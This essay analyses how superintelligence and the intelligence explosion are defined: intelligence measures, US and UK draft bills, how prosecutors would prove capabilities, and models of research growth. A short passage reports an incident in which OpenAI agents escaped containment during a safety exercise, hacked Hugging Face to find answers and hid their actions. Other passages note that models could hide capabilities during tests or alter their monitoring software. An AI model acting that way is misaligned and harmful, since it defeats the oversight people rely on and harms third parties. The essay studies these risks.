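Here π is the agent, the machine being tested. An environment μ is anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards, such as a game, a puzzle or a simulated world. E contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate, provided its total rewards never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward added up over all these environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

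The formula gives sensible results in some easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is a single, fairly complex environment and it can do nothing in any other. A crude learning program scores higher, though it only records which actions have led to rewards.

An inspector still could not use the measure. No program can calculate K for every environment, because no general method can prove that a given description of an environment is the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the measure is "not straightforward".

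K also depends on a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. Choosing one is like choosing a programming language, since a description that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Hutter reply that switching machines lengthens a description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between them, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But K is in the exponent of an environment's weight, so a difference of only ten bits can change the weight about a thousandfold, which could reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different things. The preference for simple environments rests on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

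As a workable substitute, Legg and Hutter suggested measuring the agent on a large sample of simulated environments and replacing K with a computable measure of complexity that accounts for running time. An inspector could run such a test. But somebody would have to choose the sample, the reference machine and, because the mathematics does not set one, the score that counts as superintelligent. A company that failed could challenge each of those choices.

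### Four machines

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a useful first case because its generation of AI is uneven. Genewein and colleagues list some of the year's mathematical results, including two by OpenAI's AI. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time under an outside force. It also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Both were famous questions that human experts had failed to settle.

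AI agents compare less well with humans on ordinary paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores rose very sharply in a year, but Fable still fell short of a professional on most projects. The proofs and the freelance score don't all come from one system, so they describe the state of the technology better than they describe Fable alone.

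Fable does not meet any of the table's definitions of general superintelligence, because all of them require superiority across a broad range of tasks. It is harder to determine whether Fable is "competent" AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues. The index compares a system with one professional per project, which does not give a percentile, and freelance projects are only a part of intellectual work. The index also could not identify a superintelligence, since a system that always did at least as well as the professional would score 100%, even if it were far beyond any professional.

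Suppose that thousands of agents are superhuman only when they work together. Each writes code or checks an argument about as well as a good graduate, but the group outperforms any research institute. Something similar has already happened in mathematics. *Live Science* reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 agents found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours.

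In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But he allowed that a superintelligence might be "an ensemble of networked computers", so whether a group of AI agents qualifies depends on whether they amount to one intellect. Under his later definition of collective superintelligence, they qualify if they are good enough at enough things. Genewein and colleagues say that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances. They set the threshold at the ability of large groups of experts so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives. Agents that outperform every person but not a large corporation would fall below that threshold.

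An inspector would have to decide what to test. If the law covers "an AI system" and the inspector examines one agent, they will find that it performs about as well as a competent graduate. The superhuman performance depends on how many agents the company runs and how it organises them, and the company can change both the day after the inspection.

A system that is superhuman only at cyberattack is much easier to classify. Morris and colleagues would class it as superhuman narrow AI, alongside AlphaFold. Genewein and colleagues explicitly rule out systems that excel in a single domain, and the universal measure would presumably give it a low score, as it does Deep Blue. It is right not to call this system a superintelligence, since it cannot run a company or discover a drug. But it might be able to shut down a hospital network, and a safety duty that applied only to superintelligence would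 not cover it.

It is unclear how narrow such a system would be, since attacking a well-defended network involves programming, planning and often deceiving employees. The degrees of generality that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose would help answer this. AI already has some of these skills. Genewein and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs. The flaws could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control over it.

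The hardest case to classify is a system of ordinary human ability that its owner runs as millions of fast copies. In Bostrom's terms, it is a speed superintelligence and perhaps a collective one, but not a quality superintelligence. Aguirre's chapter supports both counting it as superintelligence and excluding it. The chapter's table lets a system qualify through speed, but its "bare baseline" for superintelligence is many AGIs that run at 100 times human speed and are each much more capable than the top human expert.

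In the comparison by Genewein and colleagues, if the group has 50,000 experts, ten years of their work comes to 500,000 person-years. A million copies at 100 times human speed do 100 million person-years of work in one year, 200 times as much. The copies would win easily if only the quantity of labour mattered, but they are average, and it is not clear that any number of average people could find a proof that defeated the best mathematicians. *Superintelligence 5* notes that adding minds helps only where a task can be split up. A person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

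This case also shows why the blank for cost matters. Legg and Hutter left computing cost out of intelligence. They argued that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That is reasonable for the concept, but the number of copies an owner can afford depends on cost. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload could fall at least fourfold a year if current trends hold. At a fourfold annual fall, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If speed and the number of copies count, the same software could become superintelligent because computing got cheaper. An inspector would then have to examine the owner's computing budget as well as the model.

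### Uneven ability and the weakest skill

Researchers call an ability profile like Fable's "jagged". OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* uses "spikey" for systems that beat the smartest humans in some intellectual competitions but still have serious weaknesses. Aguirre concludes that there is no "human level" for AI to reach. People differ greatly at any given task, and even if someone fixed a human level for each ability, AI would be far above it in some and well below it in others.

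If this is right, any single threshold is arbitrary, because somebody has to decide how much each ability counts and no fact about the machine determines the answer. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth. GPT-5 earned none of the 10 points for long-term memory storage and 57 of the 90 points for the other abilities, a total of 57%. If storage counted for 30% of the total and the weights of the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, the same test results would give 44%. Without storage they would give 63%. A law with a 50% threshold would therefore cover GPT-5 under some weightings and not under others.

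A line does not need weights if it is set at the weakest relevant skill. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) formalises this. A system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, so brilliance in mathematics cannot make up for a poor memory. Its result in each family is its worst score on any of that family's tests. The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues has the same structure at the top, since only full marks in all ten abilities give 100%. But a system with perfect marks in nine abilities and no ability to store memories would still score 90%, and so appear close to meeting the definition.

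It makes sense to judge an AI system by its weakest skill, because that skill can determine whether the system can replace people or operate without them. A system that cannot remember last week's work, for example, needs people to keep track of that work, however clever it is. But this rule is hard to apply because it requires a sound test of every skill on the list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing efforts do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

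A threshold based on a system's weakest skill would also be reached late. A system could be far beyond human experts in every listed ability except one and still fall below the threshold, and a developer who wanted to avoid regulation could leave that ability undeveloped. A longer list would make this kind of avoidance easier. A list that covered all human intellectual work would exempt the cyberattack system.

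So the reply depends on which skills count as "relevant", and that depends on the danger. For cyberattack the list might be short: finding flaws, writing programs that exploit them, moving through a network and avoiding detection. A system that passed a threshold on all four would need strict security even if it was poor at unrelated tasks, such as writing letters. This threshold is less arbitrary than one for intelligence as a whole, because network defenders can explain why each skill is on the list and test for it separately.

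## Superintelligence in draft laws and official documents

Since September 2025, legislators in the United States and Britain have introduced three bills that define superintelligence, none of which has become law. Under the earlier American bill, a system must have three traits to count as superintelligence, while under the later one either of two is enough. The British bill does not mention human intelligence. In all three, provisions other than the definition mostly determine who has to do what.

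### Three traits and a research programme

In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, numbered S.2938 in the U.S. Senate. Under the bill, AI is superintelligent if it has all of the following traits, or if someone could "easily" modify it to have them:

- It can work autonomously and effectively for "long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
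- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning.
- It can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", which poses grave risks to humanity.

The senators did not specify which humans AI must be compared with or how to count domains. They set no margin by which AI must exceed humans, because matching them is enough. The trait about self-modification is so hedged that it excludes very little. An AI agent that can write and run programs on its own computer could plausibly alter the software that monitors it, so it arguably has this trait already. Whether a system meets the definition therefore depends mostly on the human comparison.

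The bill defines an "AI system" as a particular model, program or tool, but it defines superintelligence as a kind of "artificial intelligence", which it treats more broadly, as a technology. A company running thousands of cooperating agents therefore could not escape the definition just by showing that each agent has modest abilities. The senators may not have intended the wording to have this effect.

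The bill does not prohibit superintelligence, so a company would have little reason to try. The term appears only in instructions to the Department of Energy, which would run a testing programme. The department would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation, if it "seems likely to arise". Companies' duties depend on a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. Developers above it must join the programme and hand over code, data and other material on request, and they may not release the system until they comply. The fine is at least $1 million a day, and an official can decide whether a company owes it without judging how intelligent its system is.

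The definition is good enough for this purpose. Researchers can report that a system works alone for days but fails at many ordinary tasks, and Congress can draw its own conclusions.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

A year later, on 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that uses a similar phrase in a ban backed by a criminal penalty. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on any system with capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or that someone could easily modify to have them. The ban would also cover AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

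The first half closely follows the wording of S.2938, with two changes. It replaces "most domains or tasks" with "a broad range of domains or tasks", which is easier to satisfy. It also makes human-level performance sufficient by itself, while in S.2938 it counts only alongside autonomy and self-modification. The consequences would also be very different, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty" for companies.

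A system that only matches people is AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that "superintelligence" generally refers to AI that surpasses both AGI and current models. But a machine with a perfect score on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues would plausibly have fallen under the proposed ban.

The sponsors used inconsistent standards even on the day of the announcement. The release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence". In the same release, Casar wanted to ban systems "too powerful to control". A machine could match human intelligence without surpassing it, and could do either while remaining under control.

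The sponsors would probably reply that a ban has to apply before the danger point. Sanders compared the industry to a driver racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than ease off the accelerator. If a human-level system could do AI research, superintelligence might follow AGI quickly, and a prosecutor who had to wait for superintelligence might be too late. This is a reasonable argument for banning AGI, but not for calling it superintelligence. Judges would apply the definition whatever the label, since a legislature may define a term as it pleases. But a voter or legislator who supports a ban on machines far beyond human ability may not support a ban on machines that match it.

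Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposed the proposal within hours in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He called a permanent American ban on research into superhuman AI too broad, and thought the proposal naive about the difficulty of benchmarking, or comparing systems on standard tests. He also feared that authoritarians could "play games with the rules". He can see a case for a temporary pause, though, and he told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency.

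Marcus preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre, the physicist whose definitions of AGI and superintelligence appeared earlier. Aguirre would let developers continue with narrow tools, and with systems significantly below "the current frontier" in software development, cyber and autonomous abilities. They could build anything more capable only after convincing an independent authority that it was safe. This wording compares AI systems with each other instead of with people, which is easier because two systems can take the same test. But the word "current" introduces a new ambiguity. If it means current at the time of each decision, the permitted level rises whenever the authority approves a stronger system.

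The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September apparently no longer uses the word "match." *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill as covering a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) also describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. The alternative test now covers the destruction of humanity as well as its disempowerment.

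The change answers part of the objection about AGI. A system that is only as good as people no longer qualifies, but one that is slightly better at slightly more than half of all tasks apparently does. Whether a system qualifies then depends on who "human" refers to. If it means an average adult, today's leading systems may already qualify, because most adults cannot program, translate or prove theorems. If it means the best specialist in each field, they probably still fall well short.

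The introduced bill also contains a much wider prohibition. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of this term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The list includes the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also reports helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. Self-modification alone would therefore be enough to prohibit a system under this bill, whereas S.2938 counts it only in combination with two other traits.

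Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The best evidence for this comes from the sponsors, who said in their September press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of prohibited traits. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but the list does not obviously leave room for that. A poker program that bluffs is deceiving humans, so it would also display a prohibited trait unless the statute excludes games.

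These provisions make the dispute over "match or exceed" less important than it looked in early September. Any system that could plausibly exceed humans in most domains would almost certainly have a precursor trait, so a prosecutor could charge the developer for that trait without mentioning superintelligence.

### Power over the state

The British bill defines superintelligence without comparing it to humans. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill and, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*, had support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The May draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom". The damage must result from its capabilities to "neutralise,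 displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police) as they carry out their functions.

The definition had hardly changed by September. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel's bill with "capability" where the May draft has "capabilities", a difference unlikely to affect any case.

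This approach has an advantage over the American ones because nobody has to list intellectual tasks, weight them or choose a representative human. The definition is based directly on the reason for the ban, which is that a machine might be able to defeat the institutions meant to control it. A system can qualify by having one very dangerous skill, but not merely by writing better novels than any person.

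But the definition does not require the machine to act by itself. Elsewhere, the draft says an AI system has a capability "independently" if it works without meaningful human direction over the important steps. It applies that test to individual dangerous skills but not to superintelligence. An AI weapon that let a hostile army defeat British forces would therefore seem to be a superintelligence, even if it did nothing without an order. Yet Sobel told MPs that superintelligent AI would be "an entity in its own right", capable of improving itself, replicating itself and resisting shutdown, Pinsent Masons reports. His bill's definition includes none of those abilities.

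Whether a system qualifies also depends on how well the British state is defended. If the police and the army moved to better-protected networks, a system that could have disabled them last year might no longer be able to. It would then stop counting as a superintelligence, even though the system itself had not changed. This is defensible in a security law, because the danger has fallen, but it is awkward for a developer, who does not know how well the Ministry of Defence protects its networks and could not lawfully test them.

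Sobel had earlier proposed a different definition in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, which would let a minister order British data centres to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. It describes superintelligence as AI able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Unlike the later bill, this wording requires autonomy, and a system has to meet all three conditions. The third condition is the strangest because it depends on how other governments would react. A system able to take over every government computer in Britain might not meet the definition, because it might not upend international stability.

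The amendment's vagueness would do less harm than the later bill's, because a minister who shut down a data centre on a false alarm could turn it back on.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation behind Yudkowsky and Soares's campaign, published a draft international agreement that defines superintelligence by both comparison with humans and the threat it poses. Under this definition, superintelligence is AI whose cognitive performance is so far above human that it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. That is a far higher bar than the British definition, because a machine that could overthrow only one government would not meet it. MIRI did not expect inspectors to apply the definition to actual machines. Under the draft, anyone who develops AI beyond the agreement's limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build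 superintelligence.

### The four machines under each text

The four test machines from the previous section show where the texts differ. The American ban has two columns because its comparison with humans and its list of precursor traits lead to different results.

| Machine | S.2938 | Sanders–Casar: comparison with humans | Sanders–Casar: precursor traits | UK bill: power over the state | Kill switch amendment |
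|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, brilliant at some tasks and weak at others | Arguable: depends on which humans and which tasks | Arguable, for the same reason | Yes, if the sponsors describe current models correctly | Unknown | Unlikely to meet all three conditions |
| Thousands of agents, superhuman only together | Possibly, since the definition covers AI as a technology | Only if the group is one "system" | Yes, if the group can automate AI research | Only if the group could defeat one of the authorities | Only if it could also escape oversight and upset other countries |
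| A system superhuman only at cyberattack | No | No | Yes, hacking is on the list | Yes, if it could disable police or military networks | Unclear: it may threaten security and nothing more |
| A system of ordinary ability, run as millions of fast copies | Yes, if it can also work alone for long periods and alter itself | Yes under the summary, unclear under the introduced bill | Probably, since ordinary people can deceive | Depends on the number of copies | Depends on the number of copies |

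The definitions give the oddest results for the system of ordinary ability. Under S.2938 its millions of copies are irrelevant, so a single slow copy that matches people across most tasks is a superintelligence if it has the other two traits, even though nobody would find it alarming. The British definition is closer to the actual danger because it may cover the whole fleet but not a single copy. A company could therefore turn lawful software into a superintelligence by renting more computers.

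The cyberattack system is a stronger example in favor of the British approach. Both American comparisons with humans exclude it because it is narrow. The British definition would include it if it could shut down military communications, but would probably exclude a system that could only shut down hospitals, even if many patients died, because hospitals are not among the listed authorities.

The list of precursor traits covers almost everything in the table. In Schuett's terms it avoids being under-inclusive by becoming over-inclusive.

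### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Under S.2938, the government can collect the daily fine without proving anything about superintelligence. It has to show how much computation went into training and that the company failed to cooperate.

Under the human comparison in the Sanders–Casar bill, the prosecution would have to convince a jury that a system exceeds people in most domains. The defence could call a psychologist who divides cognition into ten abilities and an economist who divides it into thousands of occupational tasks, and the same system might exceed people in most of the abilities but few of the tasks. A similar disagreement among scientists led the court in the drug case to find the law too vague. If the indictment instead relied on a power to disempower humanity, the jury would have to assess an event that has never happened. But the summary counts even "undermining"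 the American government as an example of disempowerment, so a prosecutor could argue that a good propaganda system qualifies.

The precursor traits would be easier to prove because companies test for some of them. Reason reports that the criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. Recklessness in American law generally means consciously disregarding a substantial risk. A company's own report that its model can find and exploit software flaws would be strong evidence that it knew of the risk. A company that ran fewer tests would leave less evidence, so the bill could discourage the testing that regulators most want.

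ControlAI's British draft deals with that problem, though somewhat to the disadvantage of defendants. It makes it an offence to develop superintelligence, or facilitate its development, intentionally or with "reckless disregard". In English criminal law, recklessness usually means that the defendant saw a risk and took it anyway. The draft requires only that a person failed to give the risk "due consideration" when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done so. This standard is closer to negligence than to ordinary recklessness, and a developer who avoided testing could still be guilty. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

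The prosecution must also show a substantial risk that the defendant's work could lead to superintelligence. The draft presumes that risk if the work produced a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. Ministers would have to list four such skills: cyberattack, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. An improvement is material if someone with relevant expertise would see it as a meaningful increase in the system's capacity. The draft does not state whether a defendant may rebut the presumption.

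Suppose a security company trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that they can fix the weaknesses it finds. The model becomes much better at gaining access without human help, and it could do the same to networks whose owners had not agreed. Under the draft, deliberately improving a precursor skill counts as facilitating the development of superintelligence, and intending to produce benefits "of any kind" is no defence. The prosecutor would need an expert to confirm that the skill had improved, and evidence that the company wanted it to improve. Nobody would have to explain in court what a superintelligence is or why this model was close to becoming one.

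An individual employee has a defence only by showing that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, had no reasonable way of knowing about them, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. The company's engineers could not honestly claim that they did not intend to take part. The draft separately makes automated AI research a crime with the same penalties.

The British text makes the offence workable for prosecutors by treating an improvement in one skill as a proxy for approaching superintelligence. This proxy has little scientific support. The four skills are relevant to overthrowing a state, but a meaningful improvement in one of them does not necessarily create a substantial risk. For example, a model that gets better at earning money by selling T-shirts has improved at acquiring financial resources, which is one of the four skills. Prosecutors might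 choose not to charge its developer, but the scope of the crime would then depend on their discretion.

The May draft also has simpler faults. It attaches the fine for ignoring official precautions to a subsection that requires the minister to review a document, but the offence is two subsections later. A parliamentary committee could easily correct this.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government considered a ban the wrong approach but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. It did not reject the bill over any of the details above. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, and *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (MLex, 2026) notes that MPs often propose them to raise awareness.

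### Proving a power that nobody has used

The British definition and the American disempowerment test both depend on what a machine could do to a state or to humanity. Criminal law often deals with dangerous capacities before anyone uses them. A court can convict someone of possessing a bomb that has not exploded, because a chemist can test a sample and infer from experience with other bombs what the rest would do.

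Testers can examine parts of an AI system's capability to overthrow a state. They can have it attack a copy of a government network, negotiate with volunteers or plan a campaign in a war game. Even if it succeeds at each task, it is much harder to judge whether it could combine these skills against real opponents, who would notice, disconnect equipment and change their plans. Experts have no earlier cases to draw on, and only an actual overthrow, which the law exists to prevent, would fully demonstrate the capability.

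An AI system could also pass a safety test while hiding that it can do far more. S.2938 includes hiding "true capabilities" among the behaviours it calls scheming. ControlAI's draft tries to make tests harder to cheat by letting inspectors operate a company's system themselves, forbid the company to watch, and prevent it from keeping the details of the test. These powers protect against a company that trains its model to pass, but they might not help if the model can detect that it is being tested.

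Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

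This is good evidence that the agents could escape human oversight for a time, one of the conditions in the kill switch amendment. It would clearly count as a "loss-of-control scenario" under S.2938, but so would many ordinary bugs, because the term covers any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. It would also be strong evidence of cyberattack capability under the British draft. But to show that the same agents could neutralise an army or a police force, a prosecutor would have to argue that what worked against Hugging Face, a technology company, would also work against a state's defences, and the government might be unwilling to describe those defences in open court.

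A capability to overthrow a state is therefore a poor element of a crime, because it can hardly ever be proved beyond reasonable doubt in advance. It makes more sense as the basis for an emergency power. Under the British draft, a minister who reasonably believed that a precursor skill was approaching a dangerous level could order a developer to stop an activity, even if nobody had broken the law. A minister could reasonably issue such an order in response to the Hugging Face incident, although a jury could not reasonably convict anyone on that evidence. The order would last at most six months unless the minister renewed it.

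### "Super Intelligence" as the federal word for AI

The American government has given almost the same word a different meaning. In the week the Sanders–Casar bill appeared, President Trump told the United Nations that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it "sound fake", Roll Call reports. On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order does not change the legal definition of AI.

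The order does not change either American bill. Both define "artificial superintelligence", and a court would apply the statutory definition whatever agencies call their software. If Congress passed the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, a tax office's document scanner would not become illegal just because its manual used the term "Super Intelligence".

The order is likely to cause confusion outside the statute itself. S.2938 would have the Department of Energy tell Congress each year whether any system was approaching artificial superintelligence. Under the order, the same department would call every system it tested "Super Intelligence", including those it had found to be nowhere near artificial superintelligence. Readers would have to distinguish two nearly identical terms, one that covers even a spam filter and one for a machine that might escape human control. If official usage caught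 on and changed the ordinary meaning of "superintelligence", future laws or contracts that used the word without defining it would also be harder to interpret.

The problem would be worst in diplomacy. The Sanders–Casar bill would require the new AI department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. American diplomats would have instructions to use almost the same word for all AI, so a foreign government could mistake their proposal to ban superintelligence for a proposal to ban all AI. The negotiators would have to define the term in the treaty, as MIRI's draft does, or avoid it.

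## The intelligence explosion as a law of growth

A bill can define superintelligence by what a system could do at a given time, but a definition of an intelligence explosion has to describe change over time. Some writers define it by its cause, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. Others define it by its rate, or how much progress happens in a year, or by its mathematical form, the type of curve that progress follows.

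These definitions can conflict when applied to the same events. Suppose AI systems take over a company's research, and progress becomes ten times faster, then continues steadily at the new pace. This is an intelligence explosion if the term is defined by cause, because AI is improving AI, or by rate, because the company makes a decade of progress every year. It is not one if the term is defined by the form of growth, because the curve keeps its old shape at ten times the speed. Ord uses a case like this to warn that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of the curve.

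### Cause and rate

The most detailed account of the cause comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. They distinguish three feedback loops:

- In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and other software that go into building AI. The main delay is the time it takes to train a new model, about three months.
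- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them. Manufacturers then need many months to fit the new technology into their factories and produce a stock of chips.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years.

Davidson and his co-authors expect the software loop to start first, because it has the shortest delay and involves no physical work. If that loop is strong enough on its own, it produces a software-driven explosion. If it isn't, an explosion could still come later, once AI has also automated chip design or the whole supply chain. Which loops drive the explosion affects which governments could intervene. They think a software-driven explosion would most likely happen in the United States, whereas one that needed better chips would also depend on countries such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands.

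A feedback loop alone is too weak a condition for an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, introduced in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and some of those researchers worked at Xerox, so the copier slightly sped up the development of better copiers. This was a real feedback loop, but it died out almost at once.

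Davidson and colleagues therefore add that the loop must make AI progress very fast. They do not specify how fast, because they consider any exact cutoff "ultimately fairly arbitrary". They are right, but an arbitrary number can still make a workable rule, as a speed limit does, and leaving the number out causes more trouble. For example, Chan and colleagues describe advances that would otherwise take years happening in "months or less". Read literally, this includes two years of advances in eleven months, which is only a little over twice the normal pace, whereas their main numerical example is a tenfold increase.

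MacAskill and Moorhouse give a number, a century of progress in a decade, and explain it in their footnotes. They assume that the world's research effort normally grows by 4% a year and that this raises productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by 1.25% a year. At that rate, productivity grows to about three and a half times its starting level in a century. To achieve the same growth in ten years, research effort would have to increase roughly 600-fold over the decade, doubling about once a year.

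This measures something different from the tenfold figure in Chan and colleagues' example, though the two sound alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse count technological progress in general, under the name "technology explosion". AI could improve enormously for several years before factories and laboratories used it enough to meet this standard. They also count total progress, so a decade could qualify even if medicine did not advance at all. Forecasts of "a century in a decade" and "years in months" could both be right about the same decade, or only one could be.

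### One equation and its exponent

The third kind of definition needs some mathematics. Let A be a measure of how good AI is, and let dA/dt be the speed at which A rises. The standard model is:

dA/dt = k · A^r

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly the present level of AI affects further improvement. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, the rate of improvement is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially: A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Each doubling takes the same amount of time.

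Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k · A^(r−1), which rises with A when r is above 1. Each time A doubles, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^(r−1), so the next doubling is shorter by the same factor. The lengths of the doublings form a shrinking geometric series, which has a finite sum, so A doubles infinitely often before a fixed date. This is singular growth, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by an intelligence explosion.

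Ord retells a simple version that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose the researchers who make computers faster are themselves AIs running on computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, when the speed becomes infinite. This is the standard model with the exponent r equal to 2. A smaller r postpones the date, but any r above 1, even 1.001, eventually leads to infinite speed.

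### Adding the researchers

The standard model does not explain where r comes from. For that, modellers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 68%, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, A's percentage growth rate falls as A rises. In Jones's model, steady growth therefore requires an ever-growing number of researchers, which is roughly what has happened in most fields.

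AI changes this because it can supply the researchers. Suppose A measures efficiency, so that doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If C is the company's stock of computing power, then L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C is held fixed, this is the standard model again, with exponent 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 when λ is greater than β. This means progress accelerates if the extra research labour that each improvement supplies outweighs the extra difficulty of the next one.

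Two papers use the letter r for different quantities. Ord's r is the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Chan and colleagues' r is the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. The two are always on the same side of 1, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but their values can differ greatly. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.25, Ord's r is 1.5 and Chan and colleagues' is 3. From here on, r means the ratio.

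The step from efficiency to labour also limits what the equation can describe. A rises when the same kind of AI researcher becomes cheaper to run, so an explosion in this model means a rapidly growing number of researchers who are about as clever as before. Ord therefore objects that such models describe an efficiency explosion. He regards them as a lower bound, since a company could also direct its research towards making AI cleverer, and presumably would when that was more worthwhile.

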